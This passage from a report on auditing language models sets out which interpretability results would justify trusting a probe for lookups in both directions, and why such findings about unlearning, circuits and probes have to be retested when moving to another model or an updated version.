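| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Overlap well above that with unrelated tasks | The two directions share specific components |
| Ablation harms both directions much more than unrelated tasks | Both directions depend on those components |
| The patched model answers "Heron" | Changing the common record may change both answers |
| The probe also detects lookups from client to project | The alarm covers both directions in this model, on questions like those tested |

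Only the last result would justify relying on the existing probe. The others would be good reasons to expect the probe to work, but the auditor would still have to test it.

### Repeating the audit in another model

These findings may not hold for other models. In the unlearning experiments by Dahal and colleagues, NPO left 79.1% of the answer in the untrained direction in Llama but 27.0% in Mistral. The models also differed before unlearning and in how well NPO worked in the trained direction. Still, an auditor who judged Llama by the Mistral result would have greatly underestimated how much of the answer remained in the untrained direction.

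How circuits relate to one another also varies between models. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* grouped ten tasks by how well each task's circuit worked on the others, then compared the groupings across five models. The correlations were 0.95 to 0.98 among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.45 to 0.59 between Llama-3.1-8B and each of the others. Neither model family nor size explained the pattern, so an auditor can't assume that a similar model will behave the same way. The comparison of number circuits across Qwen, Llama and Gemma also found differences.

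Tigges and colleagues found that models of very different sizes used similar algorithms to work out who receives the drink, although larger models used more components. Within a single model, the attention heads that carried out the algorithm could change even late in training. An auditor can therefore use the algorithm found in one model as a hypothesis about another, but has to find the components again.

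The same applies when the consulting firm updates its own model. The auditor would need to repeat the questions in both directions and retest each probe, even if the new version differs only by some further training.
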